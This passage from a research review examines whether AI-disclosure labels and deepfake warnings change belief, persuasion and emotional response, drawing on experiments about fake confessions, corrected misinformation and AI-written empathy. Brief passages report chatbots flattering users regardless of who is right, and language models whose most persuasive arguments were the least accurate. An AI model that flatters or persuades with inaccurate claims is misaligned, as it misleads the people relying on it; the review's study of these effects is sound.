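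Other results, however, suggest that health is a special case. Long, Oyewole and colleagues found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that disclosing AI use at the start of public health messages made them less credible, and that readers retained 17% less of the information. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises work by Ji and Zhang, who found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss. Patients have more reason than voters to care about expertise, because they often cannot judge medical claims themselves. Lawmakers intended labels to protect people, but the labels in these studies weakened messages meant to inform them.

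### Arguments and fabricated evidence

Readers may be right to find an argument just as persuasive when it is labelled as AI-generated. Suppose someone argues that colleges should pay athletes because coaches earn whatever the market offers and athletes take part in the same business. Readers can judge this reasoning themselves, and it is equally good or bad whether a person or a machine wrote it.

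A picture or recording supports a claim in a different way. It counts as evidence because it would probably not exist if the event had not happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, expresses this as a ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{item exists} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{item exists} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A genuine recording of a confession is much more likely to exist if the person is guilty than if they are innocent, so it is evidence of guilt. A fabricated confession is about as likely to exist either way, so once viewers know that it is fabricated, it should not change how likely they think guilt is. Clark and Lewandowsky likewise write that a known fake "has no evidential connection to reality". People who are still swayed by a deepfake confession they know is fake are therefore making an error, but people who are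 persuaded by a labelled argument may not be.

Real messages mix reasoning with claims that readers can't verify from the text. Few people who read that a football player is worth $178,000 a year will look it up. Language models sometimes invent figures and quotations, so AI authorship is a reason to check such claims even if the logic is sound. It is a weaker reason when the alternative is an anonymous text, which may be no more reliable. Gallegos and colleagues had removed the errors from their messages, so trusting them did not mislead participants. The study therefore cannot show whether a label would have protected participants from false messages.

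A flattering chatbot's verdict is closer to the fabricated recording. If the chatbot would tell anyone they were right, its approval is not evidence of who was. Users may still weigh the reasons it gives, but they should ignore the approval itself.

A labelled argument can persuade as much as an unlabelled one even if readers did not weigh it carefully, because they may have ignored the label and read without much thought. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgements of whether arguments are fallacious, so readers do not always assess reasoning independently of who wrote it. The intent disclosure also made people look harder for flaws in what the chatbot wrote, which suggests that they read less critically without it.

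Distinguishing arguments from evidence does not reduce several harms of AI persuasion. One is falsehood, because a valid argument can still mislead readers if its facts are wrong. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

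A message can also mislead when every statement in it is true, by leaving out evidence against its conclusion. Readers who know that the author wants to persuade them have a reason to look for that evidence, but knowing only that the author is a machine does not give them one.

Volume and targeting cause harm even when each argument is fair. A small group can use AI to post thousands of messages and make a policy look more popular than it is. The apparent crowd of supporters is fabricated evidence. An AI label would give readers useful information here, although none of these experiments measured whether it corrects the false impression. A party that targets voters individually can make different promises to each of them, which its opponents cannot challenge because they never see them.

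## Does a deepfake still sway people who know it is fake?

In experiments, a warning greatly weakens a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt, but about half of the people who call the video fake still rely on it to conclude that the person did wrong. Some of them may not be making a mistake, because they may only have suspected that the video was fake or may have thought they were judging a character in a story.

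### Two faked confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. They made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. The first two experiments used a one-minute clip of John Carter, a fictional local government official, talking in a bar, made to look as if a companion had secretly filmed it. Carter admits that he "took the money" and laughs that the police won't find it in a safety deposit box in Jersey, according to the script they published with *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of their paper. They filmed an actor and used face-swapping software to replace his face with another actor's.

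In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, apologised to her followers because somebody had seen her eating a burger. This time the team generated the whole video with AI software trained on a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story.

The specific warning appeared before the video. Only the second experiment also tested the generic warning. Both warnings came with a short explanation of what a deepfake is.

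After the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, or whether Palmer had been seen eating a burger, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answers in their own words. Two raters sorted the explanations by whether they referred to the video, the warning, both or neither, to measure what share of people judged the person guilty because of the video.

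| Experiment | What people saw | People | Mean guilt rating | Judged guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confession obscured by noise (control) | 100 | −0.40 | 12.0% |
| 1 | Deepfake, specific warning | 75 | 0.87 | 53.3% |
| 2 | Confession obscured by noise (control) | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| 2 | Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| 2 | Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
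| 2 | Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| 3 | Real recording, no warning | 60 | 2.00 | 83.3% |
| 3 | Deepfake, specific warning | 50 | 1.04 | 56.0% |

Without a warning, the deepfake of Carter was about as convincing as a real recording of an actor reading the same script, which produced an average rating of 2.18. Of the 56 people who saw the deepfake of Palmer without a warning, 87.5% judged her guilty because of it.

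The third experiment had no control group, so Clark and Lewandowsky compared the warned viewers' average with zero, the point labelled "impossible to say". This is a weaker test because nobody knows what people would have guessed about Palmer and the burger without hearing her confess.

Participants in the first experiment also rated Carter's suitability for a public position, such as a job in a tax office. On a scale where higher numbers mean less suitable, viewers who had been warned about the deepfake gave him 1.45, and the control group gave him 0.13. A politician's opponents could therefore benefit from a deepfake even if a platform flagged it before anyone watched it.

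### How much of the effect survives a warning

The second experiment is the only one with all three groups needed to calculate how much of the video's effect the specific warning removed. The unwarned group shows the full effect of the deepfake, and the control group shows what people think of Carter without the confession:

$$\text{full effect} = 2.14 - (-0.29) = 2.43$$

$$\text{effect left after the warning} = 0.62 - (-0.29) = 0.91$$

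$$\frac{0.91}{2.43} \approx 0.37$$

The warning removed about 63% of the effect, leaving about 37%. These estimates are imprecise because the groups were small (34, 37 and 48 people). Based on the published test results, the remaining share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The experiment is good evidence that some influence survived the warning, but it doesn't establish how much.

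The answer also depends on the measure. If the same calculation uses the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video, the warning left about 48% of the effect:

$$\frac{47.1 - 10.4}{86.5 - 10.4} \approx 0.48$$

The average rating fell further because it also reflects people who still thought Carter guilty but were less sure. About 42% of the deepfake's effect on the average rating remained after the generic warning, though the warning also made people doubt the real recording.

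### Did these viewers know it was fake?

If the remaining influence came only from people who rejected the warning, a more credible warning might remove it. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at people who saw a warning before the deepfake and afterwards said the video was fake.

| Experiment | Said the video was fake | Still judged the person guilty because of it | Mean guilt rating |
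|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) | 0.87 |
| 2 | 47 | 21 (44.7%) | 0.43 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 (50.0%) | 0.67 |

Altogether, 64 of these 129 people relied on a video they had called fake. In the two control groups, 17 of 148 people judged Carter guilty because of what they saw. The figures for the second experiment include 19 people who had received only the generic warning, so they had worked out for themselves that the video was fake.

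"Knew it was fake" is too strong a description of some of these people. In sorting the answers, the team counted "maybe yes", "probably yes" and "definitely yes" together. Someone who thinks a confession is only probably fake has a good reason to give it some weight. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the video is fake, would put the chance of Carter's guilt at 40% without it, and would be certain of his guilt if the confession were real. The chance that he is guilty is then

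$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.64$$

This viewer could reasonably answer "maybe yes" to both questions, but a viewer who was certain the video was fake could not, because the chance of guilt would stay at 40%.

Doubts about the warning probably explain some of the remaining influence, but the first experiment suggests that they don't explain all of it. People who accepted the warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. If doubts were the main cause, those who accepted the warning should have rated him less guilty than those who did not. The third experiment fits this explanation better. The 30 people who accepted the warning averaged 0.67, which means that the other 20 averaged about 1.6.

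Many viewers relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the first experiment, 32 of the 52 people who thought the video was fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, while 22 mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of 30 pointed to the video and 6 to the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky think this suggests that people did not fully trust the warning, which seemed to come from the social media platform. If they are right, warnings may become less effective as deepfakes improve and viewers can no longer find defects that confirm them.

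The team's exclusion rule may also have exaggerated the remaining influence. To stay in the first two experiments, people who watched an audible confession had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money. Anyone who read the warning, decided the video was worthless and stopped listening would have failed this check. It removed 29 of 222 people in the first experiment and 49 of 338 in the second.

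### A faked witness

Two newer experiments by Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, avoid several of these problems. Each experiment had 1,250 British participants, or about 250 per group, and the team excluded nobody from the analysis.

Participants read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run crash that seriously injured a woman. It included a statement from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the dangerous road and said the culprit would be caught. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman claimed to have seen Whittaker at the wheel. Before the video, some of them saw a specific warning for at least five seconds. The control group saw no video.

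In the first experiment, the warning lowered how guilty viewers rated Whittaker by about 0.76 standard deviations (SD), a large effect. Warned viewers still thought him much guiltier than the control group did. The test results imply that the warning removed roughly two-fifths of the video's effect.

The team also varied the witness's accent. British viewers thought the video more reliable and less likely to be fake when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, perhaps because they could hear the flaws in artificial speech more easily in a familiar accent. The team had expected viewers to find her less credible with the Indian accent. The warning worked about equally well for both accents.

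The second experiment varied the witness's reputation more directly, using a voiceover that introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The table shows how much of the video's effect on perceived guilt remained in each group, compared with people who were told she was a doctor and saw no warning. The percentages are estimates based on the published test results.

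| | Respected doctor | Convicted fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 100% | 60% |
| **Warning** | 65% | 45% |

The warning alone removed about a third of the effect, and discrediting the witness alone removed slightly more. Together they removed only about half, Spearing and colleagues report. The team had predicted that the warning would work better when the witness was already discredited, but it worked less well, lowering perceived guilt by about 0.73 SD for the doctor and 0.27 SD for the fraudster. A likely reason is that viewers already believed the fraudster less, so the warning had less belief to reduce.

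The witness's reputation still mattered to people who had seen the warning. They rated Whittaker about 0.45 SD guiltier when the accuser was the doctor. Her reputation should be irrelevant if the video is fake, because she never said the words and her honesty is not evidence about the crash. Some warned viewers must therefore have treated the video as possibly genuine. The warning allowed for this, since it described the content only as "likely to be false".

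Both teams found that a specific warning weakens the effect of a deepfake accusation but doesn't eliminate it. The larger experiments suggest that more than half of the effect can remain when the witness seems credible. The 37% in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment may differ by chance, since few people took part, or because the stories were different.

### Why false information keeps its influence

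Psychologists found this pattern long before deepfakes existed. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a news report about a warehouse fire. The report first blamed badly stored flammable materials and later withdrew the claim. Readers acknowledged the correction but still relied on the withdrawn claim when they answered questions about the fire. This is called the continued influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, it occurs even when people demonstrably remember the correction and have been told in advance that misinformation tends to persist.

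One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's mental account of what happened and why. If they remove the flammable materials from their account of the fire, nothing is left to explain how it started. An incomplete account is uncomfortable, so they keep using the false but complete one. If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, such as arson. It does, although *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* notes that an alternative cause seldom eliminates the effect entirely.

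Another explanation is that people may store both the false claim and its correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* lists related memory failures, such as remembering a claim but not where it came from. Corrections can make the problem worse because they usually have to repeat the false claim, and familiar statements feel truer.

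Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested these explanations against each other. They had 435 people read a news report that blamed a company's toxic waste for the closure of a waterworks and then withdrew the accusation. The accusation and the correction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading each statement, and others only afterwards. The researchers also asked questions during the reading to find out what role the accusation played in each person's understanding of the event.

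The credibility of the sources mattered only for people who knew it while reading, although everyone had learned about it well before the final questions. If people simply failed to recall the right information when making a judgement, it should have mattered in both groups. The more the accusation remained in someone's account after the correction, the more that person agreed with it later (a correlation of 0.57). These results favour the idea that people fail to update their accounts fully. But among those who knew the sources' credibility while reading, the account they formed before the correction also predicted their final judgements directly. Hey and colleagues suggest that the correction created a new version of events without erasing the old one.

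The gap explanation fits Whittaker's case well. Somebody drove the car, and if viewers discard the accusation, they have no suspect. Spearing and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason some influence remained. The explanation fits Carter's case less well, because viewers knew of no missing money or other event that his guilt would explain, and the idea of a bribe came only from the video.

In the classic experiments, people also receive the correction after they have absorbed the false claim, so they must revise their account. In the deepfake experiments, the warning came first, so viewers could have kept the confession out of their account from the start. Hey and colleagues' results suggest that doubts about a source help most when they are raised before the claim. Participants also probably hadn't forgotten the warning, since they answered within minutes and many then said that the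 video was fake. But they may not have thought of it while judging guilt.

Research on corrected claims about people is another reason for caution. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked participants to form an impression of a man called John from 27 short statements. One statement was damaging, such as that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read that it was untrue. In two of the three experiments, there was no reliable sign that the withdrawn claim still affected how much people liked John or what they inferred about him. In the other, where the claim was that John had kicked his dog in the head, a small effect remained. The combined results were inconclusive.

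People can often forgive John completely, so it is surprising that warned viewers still blamed Carter and Whittaker. The wording of the corrections may be part of the reason. Mickelberg and colleagues told participants that John "did NOT have an affair", which denies the event, while a deepfake warning only discredits the evidence for one. This would explain why warned viewers did not declare Carter innocent, but not why they thought him guiltier than the control group did.

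The realism of video may not be the reason either. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies, found that people formed false memories from deepfakes no more often than from written misinformation, though only two of the studies had tested this. None of the 22 followed participants over a longer period. Clark and Lewandowsky measured judgments of guilt right after the video, so their results do not show how long its influence lasts.

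### Were people judging a story?

The main objection to Clark and Lewandowsky's conclusion is that nobody in their experiments was really guilty or innocent. Carter is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. Someone watching a crime film will say the murderer is guilty while knowing he is played by an actor. Similarly, a participant could take the warning to mean that the researchers had made the clip with AI, and still answer that Carter, as a character, took the bribe. That answer would look like continued influence, but the participant would not have misjudged any evidence.

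Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people routinely make moral judgements about fictional characters, and that few viewers would acquit a character just because the film is fiction. This is a good answer to the worry that people cannot take invented cases seriously, but it supports the objection. The objection is that participants judged someone guilty as a film viewer would, while knowing that the scene was staged.

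The team also replies that participants' written explanations discussed the evidence within the story, and that none expressed confusion about the fictional set-up. But a participant who treated the clip as a film would not be confused, and might write that Carter had admitted taking the money, which the raters would count as reliance on the video. Participants also misread at least one other question. When the team asked whether the video "shows what actually happened", some answered about the noise that covered the confession, and others pointed out that Carter had only described the bribe. The team discarded that question's results.

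In the published paper, Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule out inattention to how the task was framed as a partial explanation for the video's influence. The paper's abstract includes a similar caveat, which the abstract of *Seeing is Believing* lacked.

The objection cannot explain the whole pattern, though. If everyone had treated the clip as a film, the warning would have made no difference, but it lowered Carter's guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.62. One participant said, "I can't say based on a fake video", which is how a person would reason about real evidence. The fictional frame accounts for, at most, the influence that remained after the warning, and perhaps only part of it.

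Spearing and colleagues' experiments are less open to the objection. The crash happened in the story whether or not the video was genuine, and the video was a separate item that had "surfaced on social media". The warning also said the content was probably false, so it was harder to read as a remark about how the researchers had made the clip. The accusation still kept much of its influence. However, Whittaker was fictional, and because the warning was hedged, participants had another reason to keep some belief.

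Continued influence is unlikely to occur only with invented stories. Most research on the effect uses fictional reports, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that it also occurs with real misconceptions about education. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes of real politicians lowered viewers' opinions of them even though the viewers doubted the videos. That experiment measured opinions of politicians, not belief in a specific accusation. To test whether the effect extends to accusations, researchers could ask participants what they took the warning to mean and how sure they were that the video was fake, then analyze only those who were certain that someone had fabricated the evidence against the accused.

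## Do labels reduce what people feel?

AI labels seem to make content that appears to come from a caring person, such as a message of sympathy, feel somewhat less warm. Their effect on anger, fear and dislike is much less certain, because the best-known studies of those reactions did not test AI labels.

### Measuring feelings

Researchers who ask people about their feelings usually ask about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) and arousal (how strongly it stirs the viewer). They often use a nine-point scale illustrated with cartoon figures. Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond traditional stimuli* that this scale should capture how viewers feel, not whether the scene is good or bad. Yet their own valence question began "This image is…", while their arousal question began "My reaction to this image is…". So a viewer could correctly rate the valence of a car crash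 picture as very negative without feeling upset.

Studies of political content often measure attitudes, such as how favourably people view a politician. Attitudes mix feeling with judgement. Viewers can rate a politician less favourably because they are disgusted, or because they have calmly concluded that the politician is unfit for office.

Researchers also measure bodily responses. Pupils widen when a picture arouses the viewer, although they also react to light. Electrodes on the scalp can record the early posterior negativity (EPN), a dip in voltage at the back of the head 200 to 350 milliseconds after a picture appears. Psychologists treat it as a sign of rapid, involuntary attention to emotional content. The electrodes can also record the late positive potential (LPP), which begins at about 400 milliseconds and is a sign of how much the picture matters to the viewer. Both brain responses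 are stronger for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, so researchers can't tell from either one which emotion a person feels.

### Do synthetic pictures move people at all?

A label can only reduce feelings that the content would otherwise produce. *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* (Gilbert, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-made pictures produce any. The team took pictures that emotion researchers often use, such as those of victorious athletes, everyday objects and injuries, and had an image generator make a counterpart of each. Sixty-one people viewed one set of pictures, and 48 others viewed a larger set made with a different generator. The team did not tell either group where the pictures came from.

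The table shows how closely the responses followed the usual pattern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). People usually rate pleasant pictures highest for pleasantness and unpleasant ones lowest. On the other measures, pleasant and unpleasant pictures both usually produce a stronger response than neutral ones.

| Measure | Smaller set, original | Smaller set, AI | Larger set, original | Larger set, AI |
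|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated pleasantness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Rated arousal | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Pupil size | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| LPP | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The AI pictures clearly moved people, and the ratings were almost as orderly as those for the originals. Bodily responses differed less between emotional and neutral pictures than they did with the originals. This may be partly because neutral AI pictures produced a larger late positive potential (LPP) than neutral originals. The generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Cascade, were also much less capable than current ones.

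Even pictures that look artificial can have this effect. Chiu and colleagues generated scenes of accidents, violence and disasters, and kept some that looked distinctly AI-made. The more negatively people rated a picture, the more it tended to arouse them, as with ordinary photographs. The team also describes an experiment by Demmer and colleagues in which people reported feeling emotions when they looked at abstract art, whether a human artist or a random number generator had made it.

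### Smiles and angry faces marked as fake

In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 participants photographs of real people but told them that some of the faces were AI-generated. The faces were smiling, neutral or angry, and the word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared for half a second before each one. Participants rated how positive or negative each expression was on a scale from 1 to 101. Across the group, each face appeared equally often with each word, so differences between the faces cannot explain the results.

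Smiles averaged 74.97 when marked as real and 73.12 when marked as fake, a small but statistically reliable difference. The ratings of neutral and angry faces did not reliably change. A smiling face scored 26.94 points higher than a neutral one when both were marked as real, and 25.70 points higher when both were marked as fake. The word "FAKE" therefore removed less than 5% of a smile's effect:

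$$\frac{26.94 - 25.70}{26.94} \approx 0.046$$

The team also recorded brain responses, including two early visual ones, the P1 and the N170, which peak about 100 and 170 milliseconds after a face appears. The table shows how much each response to an emotional face differed from the response to a neutral face with the same marking, in microvolts (millionths of a volt). Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

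| Response | Smile, "REAL" | Smile, "FAKE" | Anger, "REAL" | Anger, "FAKE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | −0.51* | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| N170 | −0.49* | −0.16 | −0.59* | −0.37* |
| EPN | −0.54* | −0.28 | −0.69* | −0.57* |
| LPP | 0.42 | 0.53* | 0.59* | 0.78* |

Eiserbeck and colleagues conclude that smiles no longer produce the usual early emotional response when people think they are fake, but angry faces still do. Smiles marked as fake produced no significant P1, N170 or EPN effect, although their EPN effect was still about half as large as that of smiles marked as real and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.066).

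A better test is whether the label changed the size of the response to a smile. None of the brain measures showed a significant change, and the team acknowledges that this weakens its conclusions about them. Judging by the published statistics, "FAKE" reduced the EPN effect by 0.26 microvolts, with a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.68. The data are therefore consistent with the label removing all of the response or none of it. The team also suggests that the brain "may pause and look twice" at a fake smile, because only those smiles produced a significant LPP effect, but the two LPP effects, 0.42 and 0.53, are almost the same size.

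The ratings are firmer evidence, but participants were rating the faces, not their own feelings. "Fake smile" also commonly means an insincere one, so some people may have read the word as a comment on the smile rather than the picture. Eiserbeck and colleagues argue that the words did not simply prime lower ratings, because priming should have affected ratings of angry faces too. That is evidence against a general effect of the word "fake", but not against an association specific to smiles. A label such as "Made with AI" would not have this double meaning.

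### Labels that changed looking but not the late positive potential

Mitrevska and colleagues also tested 30 people, but with more realistic labels. They showed AI-generated and real faces for four seconds each, labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. Some labels were deliberately wrong.

Labels changed how people looked at the faces. Participants' eyes paused about 4% more often on labelled AI faces than on unlabelled ones, while the number of pauses on human faces hardly changed. Pauses were about 5% shorter with a label. The team also reports a larger N2, an early brain response linked to attention, when a label was present, and a larger P3, which is linked to re-evaluation, when the label was wrong. The evidence for these brain effects is weaker than for the eye movements because their intervals include zero.

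No label changed the late positive potential (LPP) by more than an estimated 0.08 microvolts. Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the effect of disclosure does not extend to emotional processing, but the faces may have evoked little emotion to begin with. The team did not vary the faces' expressions or report what they were. The AI faces came from simple prompts such as "photo of a woman", and the human ones from a standardised research database. The team also chose AI faces that earlier raters had consistently recognised as artificial, so viewers would have learned little from a correct label.

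The analysis could also have hidden an effect. It grouped the labels by whether they were correct, which put "Made with AI" on an AI face together with "Made by a human" on a real one. If the AI label weakened the response and the human label strengthened it, the two changes could cancel out. Any hidden effect was probably not large, since the average responses in all six combinations of face and label overlapped. The team also filtered out voltage changes slower than one cycle per second, which probably removed part of the LPP because it is a slow wave. Gilbert and colleagues used a lower cut-off of 0.2 cycles per second.

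The team chose a sample of 30 to detect a medium-sized effect, about half a standard deviation between two conditions. The published intervals for the labels' effects on the N2 and P3 extend about 0.2 microvolts on either side of the estimate. If the LPP estimates were equally precise, the data would rule out changes larger than roughly 0.3 microvolts. In Eiserbeck and colleagues' experiment, an angry expression raised the LPP by 0.59 to 0.78 microvolts. A label that removed a quarter of that response would change it by less than 0.2 microvolts, which the team's experiment could easily have missed. The comparison is approximate because the two laboratories processed their recordings differently.

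Mitrevska and colleagues contrast their null result with an earlier study's LPP effect for fake smiles, which they attribute to that study confounding belief with appearance. This criticism is mistaken, because the earlier study showed the same smiles with both labels. The two results also differ little, since neither study found that a label reliably changed the LPP.

### Faked speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

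Viewers can think less of a politician after seeing a deepfake, even when they doubt it is real. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) found this in the United States and the Netherlands, and also tested whether corrections help. According to Petrova, more than 3,000 adults answered three surveys over about a week in 2021. Some Americans saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch version, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

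Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches. Some then read a point-by-point fact-check, which further lowered belief in the video but did not repair opinions of the politician. The tips on recognising false news that others read before the video made almost no difference to anything the team measured.

The study tested fact-checks and media-literacy warnings, not AI labels, so it does not directly estimate what a label would do. A fact-check comes after the video and explains what was false about it, whereas a label is shorter but can appear before or during the video. The result is still a reason to doubt that labels reduce what people feel, because a detailed correction gives viewers all the information a label would and more.

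A fact-check can only undo damage caused by believing a video, and most viewers already doubted these videos. The rest of the damage may have come from seeing the politician paired with repellent words, whether or not the words were real. In the American experiment, people who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her than those who saw it once but did not find its claims more believable, which supports this explanation.

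The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents' opinions were already so low that they could not fall much further. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. The Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

Corrections worked better in Dan (2025), *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, which showed 2,085 people material that falsely implicated a politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos worsened viewers' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, while text-only versions did not cause substantial damage. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it. The two studies' results may differ because a scandal is more plausible than a moderate politician suddenly turning extremist. If more of Dan's viewers believed the videos, more of their dislike would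 have depended on that belief, and a correction could remove it.

These studies give conflicting results on whether dislike persists after a correction. The experiments on guilt similarly did not settle how much an accusation still influences people after a warning. How an AI label affects dislike of real politicians is still a guess based on other kinds of correction.

### Sympathy from a machine

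The best evidence that AI labels change feelings comes from studies of supportive messages. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received sympathetic replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a human. When people thought a human had written the replies, they found them more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

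An earlier version of the work, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, confirms that the team measured these emotions separately from how empathic the reply seemed. This matters because a reader can judge a message cold without feeling worse. In these studies, both the judgements and the feelings changed.

The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. A sympathetic message can offer a helpful way of seeing a problem, which is equally helpful whoever wrote it. But the message is also evidence that somebody took the time to think about the reader and cares how they are. Learning that AI wrote it removes most of that evidence, so feeling less comforted is reasonable and not simply prejudice against machines.

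Suspecting that AI was involved can have a similar effect, even without a label. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a reply attributed to a human found the reply less empathic and supportive.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that about 1,050 people rated medical advice as more empathic when it was attributed to a human than to AI. The difference was 0.27 SD (95% interval 0.12 to 0.42). Advice attributed to a human working with AI was rated no more empathic than advice attributed to AI alone. A doctor who discloses that AI helped draft a message might therefore lose as much perceived empathy as if AI had written all of it. However, participants rated the advice itself, not how it made them feel.

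All of these comparisons are between a human label and an AI label, so part of the gap may come from the human label making a message seem warmer than it would with no label. That is probably a minor problem for personal messages, since most people would assume a person wrote a sympathetic note. It is a bigger problem for chatbots. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI did not reliably change how understood users felt, most likely because they already knew it was AI, so none of the warmth they felt depended on thinking it was human.

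The benefit of having AI write a message can also offset the effect of labelling it. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate the same text as less empathic when they think AI produced it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment in which these effects cancelled out. AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did, but when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both.

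### Songs and other art attributed to AI

Being moved by a song might also depend on imagining the person behind it. *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read short descriptions of either human musicians or AI models, then heard three songs supposedly by them. The lyrics were in Norwegian so that their meaning would not affect the result. Participants then rated their feelings and judgements on 100-point scales.

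The table shows how much attributing a song to AI changed its rating when the rest of the description was morally neutral. A negative number means a lower rating for songs attributed to AI.

| Response | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling moved | −4.3 | −10.4 to 1.8 |
| Feeling connected to the music | −2.3 | −8.6 to 3.9 |
| Wonder, tenderness and similar feelings | −3.5 | −8.3 to 1.2 |
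| Power and joy | −1.0 | −6.4 to 4.4 |
| Sadness and tension | −0.6 | −4.4 to 3.1 |
| Beauty of the song | −5.7 | −11.5 to 0.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Fleckenstein and colleagues report that it made no difference whether a song was attributed to a human or an AI. The experiment was not precise enough to support such a firm conclusion. The 4.3-point fall in feeling moved is roughly 0.14 SD, about the size of the usual effect of AI labels on belief, and the interval includes a fall more than twice as large. All of the pleasant responses also differed in the same direction, but this adds only a little evidence because people who enjoy a song tend to rate it highly on everything.

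Listeners did respond to other information about the musician. They felt 6.6 points less moved when the description portrayed a human musician as abusive than when it was neutral. The experiment could measure this difference more precisely than the difference between the human and AI versions, because each person heard songs with both kinds of description, while the human and AI versions went to different people.

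Other research suggests that labels affect the meaning people find in music. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, listeners imagined a story for about 50% of pieces labelled as AI-composed and 57% of those labelled as human-composed. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference. Imagining a story is one way music can become moving, although it is not itself an emotion.

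The effect of a label also depends on the type of music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes experiments in which an AI label made people like classical excerpts less but did not consistently do so for electronic music. Perhaps listeners already expect machines to be involved in electronic music, so the label changes their response less.

How much people like a work can also change without a matching change in what they feel. Fleckenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Friedman and Taylor in which listeners liked "happy" music more, and thought it better, when told that a human had composed it, but did not report reliably different levels of enjoyment, arousal or pleasantness. Mitrevska and colleagues cite studies in which people judged visual art and poetry less favorably when told that a machine had made it. Such judgments may reflect respect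 for skill and effort, so they are poor evidence that a label makes the audience feel less.

### Are pleasant feelings easier to reduce than hostile ones?

Eiserbeck and colleagues propose that labels weaken the effect of pleasant content more than that of hostile content. They argue that an angry face may signal a threat, and reacting to a false threat is safer than ignoring a real one, whereas discounting a smile carries little risk. They also cite earlier experiments in which negative information about a person affected how others saw them even when the source was untrustworthy, while people sometimes discounted positive information from such sources. If this holds for AI labels, labeling a hateful deepfake may do little to protect the person it targets.

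The study's data only weakly support the hypothesis that the word "FAKE" reduces the effect of smiling faces more than the effect of angry faces. The word reduced the gap between smiling and neutral faces by 1.24 points, and the gap between angry and neutral faces by 0.14 points. Only the first reduction is statistically reliable, but that doesn't show that the two reductions differ from each other. They differ by about 1.1 points, and an interval for that difference, estimated from the published statistics, includes zero.

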